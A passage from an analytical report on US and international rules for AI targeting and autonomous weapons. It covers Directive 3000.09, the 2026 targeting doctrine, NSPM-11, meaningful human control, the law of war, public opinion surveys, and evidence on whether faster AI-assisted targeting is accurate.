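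CSIS proposes to define an autonomous weapon system as any agent, in a munition or in the software commanding one, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This definition would cover the ten-second case but not a recommender that waits for a click. Elsewhere in the paper, CSIS writes that the directive would then cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill. That would include the recommender, but it goes well beyond the proposed definition. CSIS wants American forces to start experimenting with autonomy now, and it regards the new definition as part of fielding such software properly, not mainly as a means of restraint.

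In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) makes the more modest proposal of updating the existing definitions. Tan attributes the problem to the lack of any agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

An officer who uses software that the directive does not cover is still bound by the law of war and the rules of engagement. Under the ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in 2020, personnel should exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and AI capabilities should be tested whether or not they are part of a weapon. But the principles do not specify an official who must approve the software before a commander relies on it.

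### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

Joint targeting doctrine, which sets out how US forces decide what to fire at, directly covers the tasks that decision support performs. The Pentagon approved a revised edition in April 2026 without announcing it. The revision is unclassified, but the latest edition available to the public is from 2018. Public knowledge of the revision comes from a June 2026 Bloomberg report, which NDTV carried.

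According to Bloomberg, a new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as human in the loop, with a human initiating actions. It also describes a future move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

The passages in the report do not specify which actions the AI would initiate. Starting an attack on a suspicious shed is far more serious than pointing a satellite at it. If the AI may start attacks while a person watches, the arrangement is human on the loop. The directive allows this, but such weapons need senior review or an exemption. A chapter about the future does not replace either, so the doctrine seems to indicate what planners expect without authorizing it.

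The same document warns that forces "must exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". An appendix on earlier difficulties with automation says that automation is no substitute for human thinking. Commanders remain responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their area, whatever tools they use. The document also notes a need for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but Bloomberg found none in it.

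A unit seems unlikely to be able to follow both the warnings and the plan once the pace rises. Under the doctrine, AI is expected to analyse intelligence at a speed and scale far beyond human capacity and to shorten the time between spotting a target and striking it. The officer in the earlier example had time to check only 6 of 60 recommendations an hour. If the software needs approval, the other 54 can wait, but if it acts under her monitoring, they go ahead unless she intervenes. A warning against over-reliance does not give her more time to check them. A cap on the number of attacks would, but Bloomberg's account does not mention one.

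Some of the automation in the doctrine does not take work away from people. For example, the doctrine suggests that AI could compare data from several platforms to corroborate what one of them has collected. Targeting experts told Bloomberg that an automatic check against public sources such as Google Maps might flag anomalies for a person to examine. Such a tool would give the officer in the example information that is independent of the first recommendation and that the officer lacks the time to collect.

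### "Always in the loop"

Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official added that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. The Pentagon announced new AI tools for targeting and battle management the same day. Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, promised a network of AI agents that would keep human judgement "at the center of every targeting decision".

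The official's statement is compatible with the doctrine as a description of June 2026, since the doctrine also treats having a human in the loop as the current practice. If the statement is read as a promise about the future, it conflicts with the doctrine, because an attack that AI initiates and a person only monitors has no human in the loop.

The Pentagon could keep both by deciding that some attacks are not "critical operational decisions", a phrase the official did not define. Stanley's wording is looser and might still apply after the change, if having an officer watch a screen and be able to press a stop button counts as keeping judgement at the centre of what happens.

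Neither statement is binding in the way the directive is, and the directive permits what the official says the department does not do. Under the directive, the Pentagon could already field an autonomous weapon with the right approvals. The official's assurance may well be accurate, but it describes a choice that officials can change without amending a rule. The assurance also rules out only formal delegation.

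### The order to rewrite the directive

Trump ordered a new version of the directive in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June. The memorandum gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive, and requires annual reviews after that because AI capabilities are changing fast.

The memorandum leaves the content of the update largely open. The new text must ensure that the department adopts AI deliberately and in ways that respect the chain of command, and it must be consistent with the memorandum's general policy. Under that policy, agencies must remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also make sure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Officials could therefore cite the memorandum to oppose senior review as a barrier or to support it as a way of assuring that AI meets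 these standards.

The memorandum does not use the phrase "human judgment". Its nearest term is "controllability", defined as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes "and take corrective action as needed". This requirement is weaker than it may sound, because the correction can come after people have been killed. Suppose an AI system attacks the wrong truck and kills the people in it, an analyst sees the wreck on video, and engineers fix the fault that night. The system was still controllable in the memorandum's sense, since people monitored the outcome and corrected the fault.

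The directive requires more of an operator-supervised weapon, whose operator must be able to intervene and end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". If the new edition replaced that condition with controllability, it would no longer specify that the operator must be able to act before such damage occurs. There is no sign that the Pentagon plans this change, and the memorandum's definitions apply only to the memorandum.

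The memorandum is broader than the directive in another respect. Its demand for controllable AI covers all AI technologies that national security agencies adopt, including target recommenders, whether or not they are called weapon systems. CSIS cites this as support for a broader definition. The memorandum also orders a separate policy on AI in national security systems within 90 days, which might be a more natural place for rules on decision support. It also orders a classified annex, which could contain rules the public will not see.

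Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, reads the standard more strictly, to mean that operators can cut a system off the moment it goes wrong. He and Michael Horowitz, who used to direct the Pentagon office that receives requests for senior review, assess the memorandum in a pair of essays, *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Horowitz writes that an update was already expected, makes sense given the pace of the technology, and could make a much-discussed text easier for the public to understand. He adds that everything depends on the update's substance, which was unknown when he wrote.

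Horowitz also welcomes the memorandum's emphasis on holding commanders accountable for how their forces use AI. The opening section refers to an unbroken chain of command and accountability. But the sentence that holds commanders responsible refers to "these obligations", and the obligations listed just before it concern free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties. It does not directly address a mistaken strike abroad. The older directive is clearer on that point because it places a duty of care on anyone who authorises or directs the use of a weapon.

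The 90-day deadline for revising the policy worried Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona. In a letter to Hegseth, he asked what would protect American and allied troops if a quick revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) described officials hurrying to meet the deadline. An earlier Pentagon order on AI contracts implied that the department would reassess its past restraints, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Gallego raised these dangers only as possibilities, and none of this evidence shows that the drafters meant to weaken the requirement.

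News coverage had reported no updated directive by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. One may still exist, because the Pentagon said nothing publicly about the targeting doctrine for about two months and could restrict a new directive in the same way. The defence secretary must notify the congressional defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons, but the committees could know of a new text well before the public does. Until one becomes public, the 2023 edition is the best available evidence of what the United States requires.

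The Pentagon is preparing to field many more of the weapons that the directive covers. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to build autonomous and robotic systems and supply them across the armed forces (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*). The command does not exist yet, but Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a plan to nominate its commander by 7 January 2027 and begin operating by 1 October 2027. Vincent writes that the command needs legislation to authorise it, but the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says the president can create it himself and may need legislation only for its special budget and purchasing powers. Under the 2023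 directive, any weapon the command supplies that can select and engage targets on its own will need two rounds of senior approval, an exemption or a waiver.

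## Meaningful human control, the law of war and responsibility

Many states and campaigners want a stricter standard than the American one. This standard, meaningful human control, requires a person to understand each use of force and be able to govern it. The phrase grew out of criticism of British policy. Ministers had promised Parliament that weapons would "always be under human control". Article 36, a British campaign group, replied in *Killer Robots* (2013) that this promise excluded very little, because somebody always sets a weapon's mission, however independently it then behaves.

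Article 36 listed three requirements and left room for more. The operator and the planners need information about the target area, the aims of the mission, the likely effects of the weapon, and why any particular object has been suggested as a target. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for what happens. These requirements apply to each individual attack. One attack may hit several objects, but control stops being meaningful if a weapon carries out a series of attacks that each need a new assessment of the target and its surroundings.

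The group was campaigning against autonomous weapons, but its demand to know why an object "has been suggested" applies equally to AI decision support. In a briefing for members of Parliament, Article 36 (2015) added that control must mean more than a person pressing a button when a computer tells them to. An officer who approves every recommendation unread still takes a positive action and can be held accountable afterwards, so only the information requirement rules this out. That requirement is also the hardest to meet, because a model that computes a score from hundreds of details of a man's phone use may produce no explanation that anyone can understand.

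### Responding to reasons, and tracing the result to a person

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined meaningful human control more precisely in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They drew on a theory of free will which holds that people control what they do if their behaviour responds to reasons and comes from a process they have made their own. They adapted this into two conditions for military systems, usually called tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. Tracing requires that the outcome lead back to at least one person who understands both what the system can do and that others may rightly blame them for its effects. The "system" includes the staff and their procedures as well as the software.

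In a hypothetical case, software recommends a strike on a house that enemy officers use as a command post, and an officer approves it. An analyst can check tracking by changing one fact at a time and asking whether the strike would still go ahead. If the enemy officers had left yesterday, the software might detect that their cars were gone and withdraw the recommendation. If a family had moved in and the software had filtered out the video clip showing them, the strike would go ahead unless somebody looked at a fresh image. The arrangement can therefore be under control with respect to the enemy's presence but not the family's.

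The tracing condition can fail even if everyone is conscientious. Suppose the officer does not know that engineers tested the model only in open country, and the engineers do not know that the army now uses it in towns. The condition requires one person to understand both facts, but each of them understands only one. A commander who had read the test results and still chose to use the model in a town would satisfy it.

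That commander's presence would not help the family, because tracing and tracking are independent conditions. If the Israeli officers who spoke to Abraham described the use of Lavender accurately, tracing may have been satisfied, because somebody learned that about one identification in ten was wrong and still let officers adopt the lists. But tracking failed, because the check for a male voice missed phones that had changed hands.

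Neither condition requires a person to approve each attack. A Patriot battery in automatic mode could satisfy both if its settings were well chosen and its crew understood them. It less clearly meets Article 36's requirement for positive action, unless switching the battery on counts. The philosophers' version is more useful for decision support, because a person always clicks to approve and the doubt is whether that click reflects any judgement.

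### How governments and the Red Cross put it

Few governments have adopted the phrase "meaningful human control" in their own policy. Five other formulations matter most. China gave the UN talks a definition of unacceptable weapons in 2018. In 2021, NATO adopted principles for military AI and the International Committee of the Red Cross set out its position on autonomous weapons. The UK published a policy on autonomous weapons with its defence AI strategy in 2022. The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it.

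| Text | What it asks for | Does it reach decision support? |
|---|---|---|
| UK weapons policy | "Context-appropriate human involvement" in identifying, selecting and attacking targets | No, weapons only |
| NATO principles | Appropriate judgement and care, and clear human responsibility | Yes, all military AI |
| Red Cross position | A ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, with limits on the rest | No, weapons only |
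| China's definition | Treats as unacceptable weapons that, among other things, nobody can stop | No, and very few weapons |
| Political Declaration | Appropriate care, trained users and a responsible human chain of command | Yes, expressly |

The British wording resembles the American, and "context-appropriate" also sets no minimum. UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons*, an early response from British campaigners, welcomed the admission that some weapons would be unacceptable but criticised the lack of detail. The UK's general principles for defence AI do apply to a program that recommends targets, and they require clear human responsibility.

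China's definition sounds stricter but covers less. It combines lethality, complete autonomy throughout the task, no means of stopping the weapon, indiscriminate effects, and an ability to learn beyond what people expected. If a weapon needs all five features to count, one with a working off switch falls outside the definition. A 2021 Chinese paper on military AI goes further by calling for people to keep weapons under control and be able to halt them at any time, but it too addresses weapons rather than decision support.

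The Political Declaration comes closest to addressing the problem of officers approving recommendations without reading them. It includes decision support in its description of military AI, and calls for states to train the people who use or approve such systems to understand their limits and guard against automation bias. But the declaration is not binding, and a state can endorse it without deciding how long an officer should spend on a target. A critic of Lavender would want a text that sets a specific limit and covers software that only makes recommendations, but none of the five does both.

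### The UN talks

The main negotiations on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that, after more than a decade of meetings, a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it should be legally binding. States took up the group's work at the treaty's five-yearly review conference, which began in Geneva on 16 November 2026.

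The UN talks on autonomous weapons ended before dawn on 21 November with a mandate for two more years. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the expert group will develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty concluded by the end of 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on one, but Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that they could not get consensus.

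The consensus rule is the obstacle, because any of the 128 parties can block a decision. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reported that around 100 countries supported early binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure also forced some formal meetings to be cancelled. Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should be ready to consider a process outside the treaty. They could point to a General Assembly committee vote the month before, in which 163 states supported negotiating an instrument. A treaty made elsewhere could be adopted without Russia's consent, but it would not bind Russia or any other state that stayed out.

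The Swiss chair and the UN's disarmament chief called the outcome a significant achievement, while the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. The chair has a point, because states had never before agreed to draft an instrument. But opponents of binding rules gave up little, since they can still refuse them in 2028.

Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover AI decision support. *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), issued by Human Rights Watch with Amnesty International and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, describes autonomous weapons as selecting and engaging targets "based on sensor processing rather than human input", and an officer's click to approve a recommendation is human input. An earlier memorandum by Human Rights Watch and IHRC, a Harvard law clinic, *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), instead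 described weapons that select and engage targets "without meaningful human control". Under that wording, one could at least argue that an AI system counts as an autonomous weapon if nobody examines its recommendations.

Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) discusses the outcome of the Geneva talks alongside the use of Claude in the Iran war and Israel's use of AI to detect hundreds of thousands of targets by the end of 2025. As far as is publicly known, people approved those attacks, so rules on weapons that fire without approval would not have applied to either practice.

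### Does the law already require a person to decide?

Whatever happens in Geneva, the existing law of war applies. Some lawyers and campaigners believe that it already reserves part of the decision for a person. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The law of war addresses persons.
2. Proportionality requires an evaluation of civilian harm against military advantage.
3. A score is not an evaluation.
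4. So a person must make the evaluation.

Both sides agree that the law applies to people. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions places the duty to take precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon's law of war manual also assigns these duties to people, and states that the law does not require a weapon to make legal determinations. Software therefore cannot itself obey or break the law, and can only help people to do so.

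Article 36 argues that assessing proportionality takes moral judgement, because nobody can explain where the tipping point between civilian harm and military advantage lies. Suppose software estimates that bombing a house will kill four civilians. A commander might lawfully accept those deaths if officers inside are directing a major offensive, but the same estimated deaths would almost certainly be excessive if the house shelters only one lookout.

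The premise about scores is easier to challenge. A programmer could add a rule that converts one quantity into the other, for instance by allowing a set number of civilian deaths for each rank of target, and the software would then output yes or no. Whoever chose the numbers has made an evaluation, but only for a whole class of attacks. The protocol refers to the advantage expected from "the attack", which suggests that each attack needs its own evaluation. The UK and several other states take "the attack" to mean the attack as a whole and not its separate parts, so a commander can weigh a linked set of strikes together. But a standing allowance of civilian deaths for every junior militant in a territory is much harder to defend.

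Language models raise a newer difficulty because they can write a paragraph that weighs the four deaths against the offensive and reaches a verdict. That looks much more like an evaluation than the figure 0.87 does. Article 36 would deny that it is one, on the ground that legal rules draw their force from people who choose to comply and could have chosen otherwise. Readers who do not share that view of law can reach the same result from the premise that the law addresses persons. However good the paragraph is, it is advice, and the commander must judge for herself whether to accept its conclusion.

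The conclusion follows for proportionality, subject to the argument about classes of attack, but not for distinction. Whether a truck carries a missile is a question of fact, and a well-tested score can be excellent evidence. Whether a man is a "militant" is partly a legal question, so that case is mixed. This limits how far the argument applies to decision support, because the best-documented tools, including Maven, mostly find and identify targets. The argument gives most protection to the proportionality judgement, where such software is least involved.

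Opponents reply that the law requires a lawful attack and a reasonable commander, but not any particular thought process. The Galić judgment of 2003 supports them. In that case, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive casualties. A commander who relies on a sound estimate and orders a proportionate strike passes that test even if she gave the decision little thought.

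British doctrine from 2011, quoted by Article 36, first described a form of decision support in which a drone finds a target and reports to a supervisor, who authorises the attack. The doctrine said it would then be "only a small technical step" for the aircraft to fire based on its own sensors, and that this would be "entirely legal" if the controlling system had properly assessed the legal principles. Article 36 called this naive, and the doctrine itself acknowledged that proportionality and distinction would be particularly hard for a machine. Calling the removal of the supervisor a small step also implies that the supervisor was contributing very little.

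The reply is right that no rule prescribes how an attacker must reason, but it overstates the importance of results. The law judges an attack by what the attacker could expect beforehand, so a reckless strike can be unlawful even if it harms nobody, and a careful one can be lawful even if it goes badly wrong. "Reasonable use" of information is also a standard for conduct, as is the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. An officer who approves an identification in 20 seconds would have to show that it was reasonable to rely on the software. She could do so if testers had measured its errors in similar conditions and she had no time for a longer check. She might then have acted lawfully even though she had in effect left the identification to the software. If nobody had measured the errors, her only justification would be that she trusted the software.

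### Who answers for a wrong approval

*Killer Robots*, a 2007 paper by the philosopher Robert Sparrow, argues that war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for each death, and that with a truly autonomous weapon nobody can be. Sparrow argues that the programmers are not responsible because they may have warned of the weapon's limits and cannot predict what it will do once it has learned from experience. The commander deployed the weapon but did not choose its targets, and the machine that selected them cannot be punished. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for others to control but are too young to bear the blame.

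Defenders of the weapons answer that commanders have always been responsible for tools they could not fully predict. A commander who shells a crowded street with inaccurate guns is to blame for that choice, even though she did not pick where each shell fell. People often call this command responsibility, which is slightly misleading because that legal doctrine makes commanders liable for crimes by subordinates that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. Software does not commit crimes, so the commander is responsible for her own decision to use it, which is a simpler and usually sufficient basis for holding her responsible.

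Criminal law rarely holds individuals responsible for honest mistakes in an attack. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, launching a disproportionate attack is a crime only if the attacker intends it and knows that the harm will be clearly excessive. An officer who sincerely believed an AI system's false label would seldom be guilty, although her state might still owe compensation. This gap in responsibility existed before AI. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after analysts misread what they were watching. The Pentagon acknowledged the mistake and punished nobody. AI could widen the gap because everyone involved in a mistaken strike could have sincerely relied on the system's output.

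Decision support seems to remove Sparrow's problem, because a named officer gives every approval. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish identified the opposite danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that the nearest human operator of a complicated automated system can similarly take the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. When the speed sensors iced over, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots suddenly had to fly the aircraft with conflicting instrument readings. Much of the public blame fell on them.

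An officer who receives 60 recommendations an hour and can check only 6 could easily become a crumple zone. The log will show that she approved the bread truck as a target, but it may not show who decided that one person was enough for the job. Under the tracing condition, the responsible person is whoever understood that 54 recommendations an hour would go unchecked and had the power to change that. This is probably her superior, unless she told everyone that she was checking them all, in which case she is responsible. Article 36's version handles this case less well because it holds accountable the people who assess the information and execute the attack, which a lawyer could read as meaning only the officer.

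### Dignity

Some critics would object to autonomous weapons even if the weapons never made a mistake and someone were always held responsible for their use. They argue that a machine cannot understand what it means to end a life, so killing a person on its decision treats that person as an object. Sceptics reply that a landmine cannot understand this either, and that the victim of an autonomous weapon is no worse off than someone killed by a soldier.

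Whether the objection applies to decision support depends on what makes the killing offensive. If the offence is that a machine chooses the victim, an officer's approval answers the objection, at least in form. If it is that nobody considered the victim as an individual, then approving a name from a scored list after a 20-second check is offensive too. This second version is more persuasive, but it is not specific to machines, because it applies equally to a bombing raid that people planned without any software on a district whose residents they never thought about.

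### What the public accepts

Human Rights Watch connects these moral objections to law through the Martens Clause, an old provision that protects people in war under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty does. It argues that fully autonomous weapons would violate both, and its claim about public conscience can be partly checked.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the UK and the US. Ipsos collected the answers online between 28 January and 2 March 2026, with quotas for age, gender and region. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Three uses were lethal and three were not, and within each group the researchers varied how much each use left to the machine. The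 averages below give each country equal weight.

| Use of AI | Nine-country average | US | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not lethal, decision support: finds supply routes in satellite images | 5.27 | 5.22 | Finland 5.04, China 5.50 |
| Not lethal, human in the loop: recommends evacuation routes | 5.15 | 5.15 | UK 4.94, China 5.47 |
| Not lethal, autonomous: controls drones that disrupt communications | 5.10 | 4.99 | UK 4.71, China 5.52 |
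| Lethal, decision support: identifies possible targets for air strikes | 5.05 | 4.85 | UK 4.67, China 5.41 |
| Lethal, human in the loop: suggests attacks during combat | 4.92 | 4.83 | UK 4.45, China 5.40 |
| Lethal, autonomous: defence system destroys enemy units without human intervention | 4.51 | 4.31 | UK 3.89, Taiwan 5.06 |

The autonomous lethal system scored lowest in every country, though only British respondents rated it below 4, the middle of the scale. Scores for lethal uses were about 0.4 points lower with full autonomy than with a human in the loop, while scores for non-lethal uses were almost the same. Identifying targets for air strikes, the use closest to Maven, scored nearly as well as planning an evacuation.

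The same people strongly agreed that machines should never decide about life and death without human control, with national averages ranging from 5.49 out of 7 in China to 6.17 in Germany. Many respondents evidently hold this principle yet tolerate a system that seems to break it. The wording may explain some of this, because the survey described a defence system, and Jungherr and colleagues expect that an offensive weapon would have met more resistance. The six uses also differ in ways other than lethality and delegation, so the gaps between them are only a rough measure of either.

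Support is probably a little lower than the averages suggest, because the averages leave out people who gave no rating, and people who objected to lethal autonomy on principle were more likely than others to give none. The share of people who said they could not assess any of the six uses ranged from 6.6 per cent in China to 28.5 per cent in France.

These numbers are difficult to apply to the Martens Clause because they show unease about machines that kill unaided, but nothing like a general condemnation. They are also less informative about decision support than the high scores suggest, because the question about air strikes did not mention what happens after the AI identifies a target. One respondent may have pictured an analyst studying each image for an hour, while another may have pictured an officer listening for a man's voice.

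## The argument that delay is a security risk

Meeting any standard of human judgement takes time, and some officials argue that the delay can cause an armed force to lose lives or a war. The argument predates the present administration. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an independent body created by Congress, warned that the United States was not ready to face opponents who used AI, and urged the Pentagon to be ready by 2025. Its vice chairman, Robert Work, had set up Project Maven in 2017 when he was deputy defense secretary.

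Hegseth turned the argument into policy on 9 January 2026. In the Department of War's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), he told senior staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In its strongest form, the argument runs:

1. The side that decides faster tends to win engagements.
2. AI decision support makes decisions faster without an unacceptable loss of accuracy.
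3. Rivals are adopting it.
4. A force that waits misses experience that it cannot buy later.
5. So the expected harm of delay is greater than the expected harm of imperfect systems.

Supporters can compare the software with the tired and hurried people who do the work now, so they do not have to claim that it is nearly perfect. They can also point out that failing to act can harm people, such as the crew of a ship that does not stop a missile. Some add that better targeting would spare civilians. But even if the first four statements are true, the fifth also depends on how likely a war is and how large each harm would be.

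### A strategy built on speed

The strategy calls military AI a race and concludes that "speed wins". The Pentagon's chief digital and AI office must report monthly on "deployment velocity" (how fast new tools reach their users) and "operational cycle-time" (presumably how fast users then finish a task). The latest commercial models should reach the forces within 30 days of their public release. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements that no statute imposes. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) points out that these include testing requirements. As written, the waiver power might also cover parts of Directive 3000.09, which is policy, not statute, although the strategy does not mention the directive.

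*The Pentagon's AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, by Abou-Elias and Hartung, argues that officials count adoption as success, whether or not the tools are reliable. This is slightly unfair, because the Pentagon's strategy also requires measures of "mission impact". But it does not require measuring how often a tool is wrong. The closest it comes is a benchmark for "model objectivity", which is meant to keep out ideological tuning.

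Hegseth did not define "imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" for how well a system's behaviour matches what its makers and users intend, while managers use it for getting departments to agree. He was accepting either that some tools would misbehave or only that some offices would object. The surrounding sentences, about cycle times and adoption rates, fit both meanings. Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, criticised the policy, telling Lyngaas that the present approach is to "sprint as fast as we can with scissors".

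The strategy's project for decision support is Agent Network, one of seven "pace-setting projects", which covers everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". This shortens the work before a decision, but the announcement gives no figure for how long the commander then spends deciding.

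The first demonstrations were due by July, six months after the strategy. Kane and Chaudhry write that the Pentagon missed this deadline and made no statement about the projects' status. The second claim is too strong, because the Pentagon had announced the launch of Agent Network in June, though that announcement contained no results.

### Twenty people and two thousand

The US Air Force colonel John Boyd described combat as a loop in which each side observes, orients, decides and acts. The side that completes the loop faster has an advantage, which is plainly true in a duel. If a missile launcher needs ten minutes to fire and drive away, a force that takes 15 minutes to strike will always be late, and one that takes eight will often hit it. Cutting the strike time from eight minutes to four helps less, and cutting it from three days to one may not help at all if the target is a bridge.

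Speeding up one step also saves no more than the time that step takes. Suppose a strike takes 60 minutes from sighting to impact, and staff spend 19 of them drawing up a plan. Software that plans in one minute would cut the total to 42 minutes.

The largest figures come from the war with Iran. US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before. Kane and Chaudhry say that the pace was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. These comparisons are hard to reconcile, because a tenfold increase implies an old limit of about 100 targets a day, when forces without Maven would already have managed nearly 500 by the second comparison. The tenfold figure resembles one that CSIS takes from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, in which an unnamed official credits image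 recognition with a tenfold gain in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold gain.

Kane and Chaudhry cite Pentagon figures showing that the campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Strikes and targets are different units, but the pace seems to have dropped after the first day. For most of the war, a shortage of aircraft, munitions or targets worth hitting may have limited US forces more than how fast they could find targets.

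The most striking public measure of Maven's benefit, according to CSIS, comes from Scarlet Dragon, the exercises in which the 18th Airborne Corps developed the system. Probasco reports that the corps matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's time-critical targeting cell, which is reputed to be the most efficient in American history. The corps did this with roughly 20 people, while the 2003 cell had more than 2,000.

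Probasco does not define "performance". General Michael Kurilla, who championed the project at the corps, judged its progress by the efficiency of targeting, so the term probably means the number of targets the cell could handle in a given time. If so, the corps did the same amount of work with about a hundredth of the people, but this does not show that it worked faster. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) nevertheless describes the result as a hundredfold cut in the time needed to target accurately, although Probasco's account of it includes no times or error rates.

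The staffing comparison may be uneven as well. For the corps, Probasco counts the people in the cell, but for 2003 she counts the staff who supported the cell, some of whom may have worked elsewhere. Satellites and networks also improved over the two decades between the cells, so Maven cannot explain the whole difference. And the 2003 cell was fighting a war, while the corps trained on simulations and then fired live rounds at practice targets, with no civilians living near the targets and no real enemy trying to fool the sensors.

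Army leaders hope to go further, to 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people did nothing else, they would have 72 seconds for each decision. But if 20 people really can do the work of 2,000, an army could assign 200 and have the other 180 only look for mistakes.

None of these figures shows that faster targeting wins wars. Abou-Elias and Hartung recall that General William Westmoreland expected electronic sensors to transform the Vietnam War, but the Viet Cong found simple ways around them. In the 1991 Gulf War, contractors and officials claimed that one laser-guided bomb could destroy one target, but Congress's auditors found that destroying a target took an average of 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions.

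### Are the faster decisions good ones?

CSIS writes that Maven can speed up targeting without sacrificing rigour or the quality of judgement, but it gives no accuracy figures. According to press accounts of earlier tests, Maven correctly identified about 60 per cent of objects, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. Maven has by all accounts improved since then, but nobody has published a newer comparison to show by how much.

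The best public evidence for the accuracy premise comes from DASH, a series of US Air Force trials in which software and staff draw up plans for the same military problems. Breaking Defense reported the results of the first trial, the second (Breaking Defense, 2025) and the third (Breaking Defense, 2026).

| Trial | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| DASH-1 | Staff with AI tools decided seven times faster | Three times as many valid solutions |
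| DASH-2 | Software produced plans about 400 times faster than staff | Some of the plans would not work |
| DASH-3 | Up to 90 per cent faster than people, who took about 19 minutes | 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable, against 48 per cent of the human ones |

The third result strongly supports the premise, within limits. People given 19 minutes to plan did worse than the best tool, which took far less time, so a commander who insisted on the human plans would have chosen worse ones. But 97 per cent is the score of the best tool, not the average one. The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* explains that the software considered risk, fuel, timing, routes and the mix of forces. A plan can be sound in all these respects and still send aircraft to the wrong target.

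In the second trial, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that the solutions were about as accurate as people's. It also mentions a case where only 70 per cent of the recommendations were valid, though one adjustment to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 per cent. At 70 per cent, 1,800 of 6,000 plans would be invalid, and someone would have to find them. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that a human would have to stay in the loop for the foreseeable future to make sure the plans were viable. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts his caution with an enthusiastic press release from a few days earlier.

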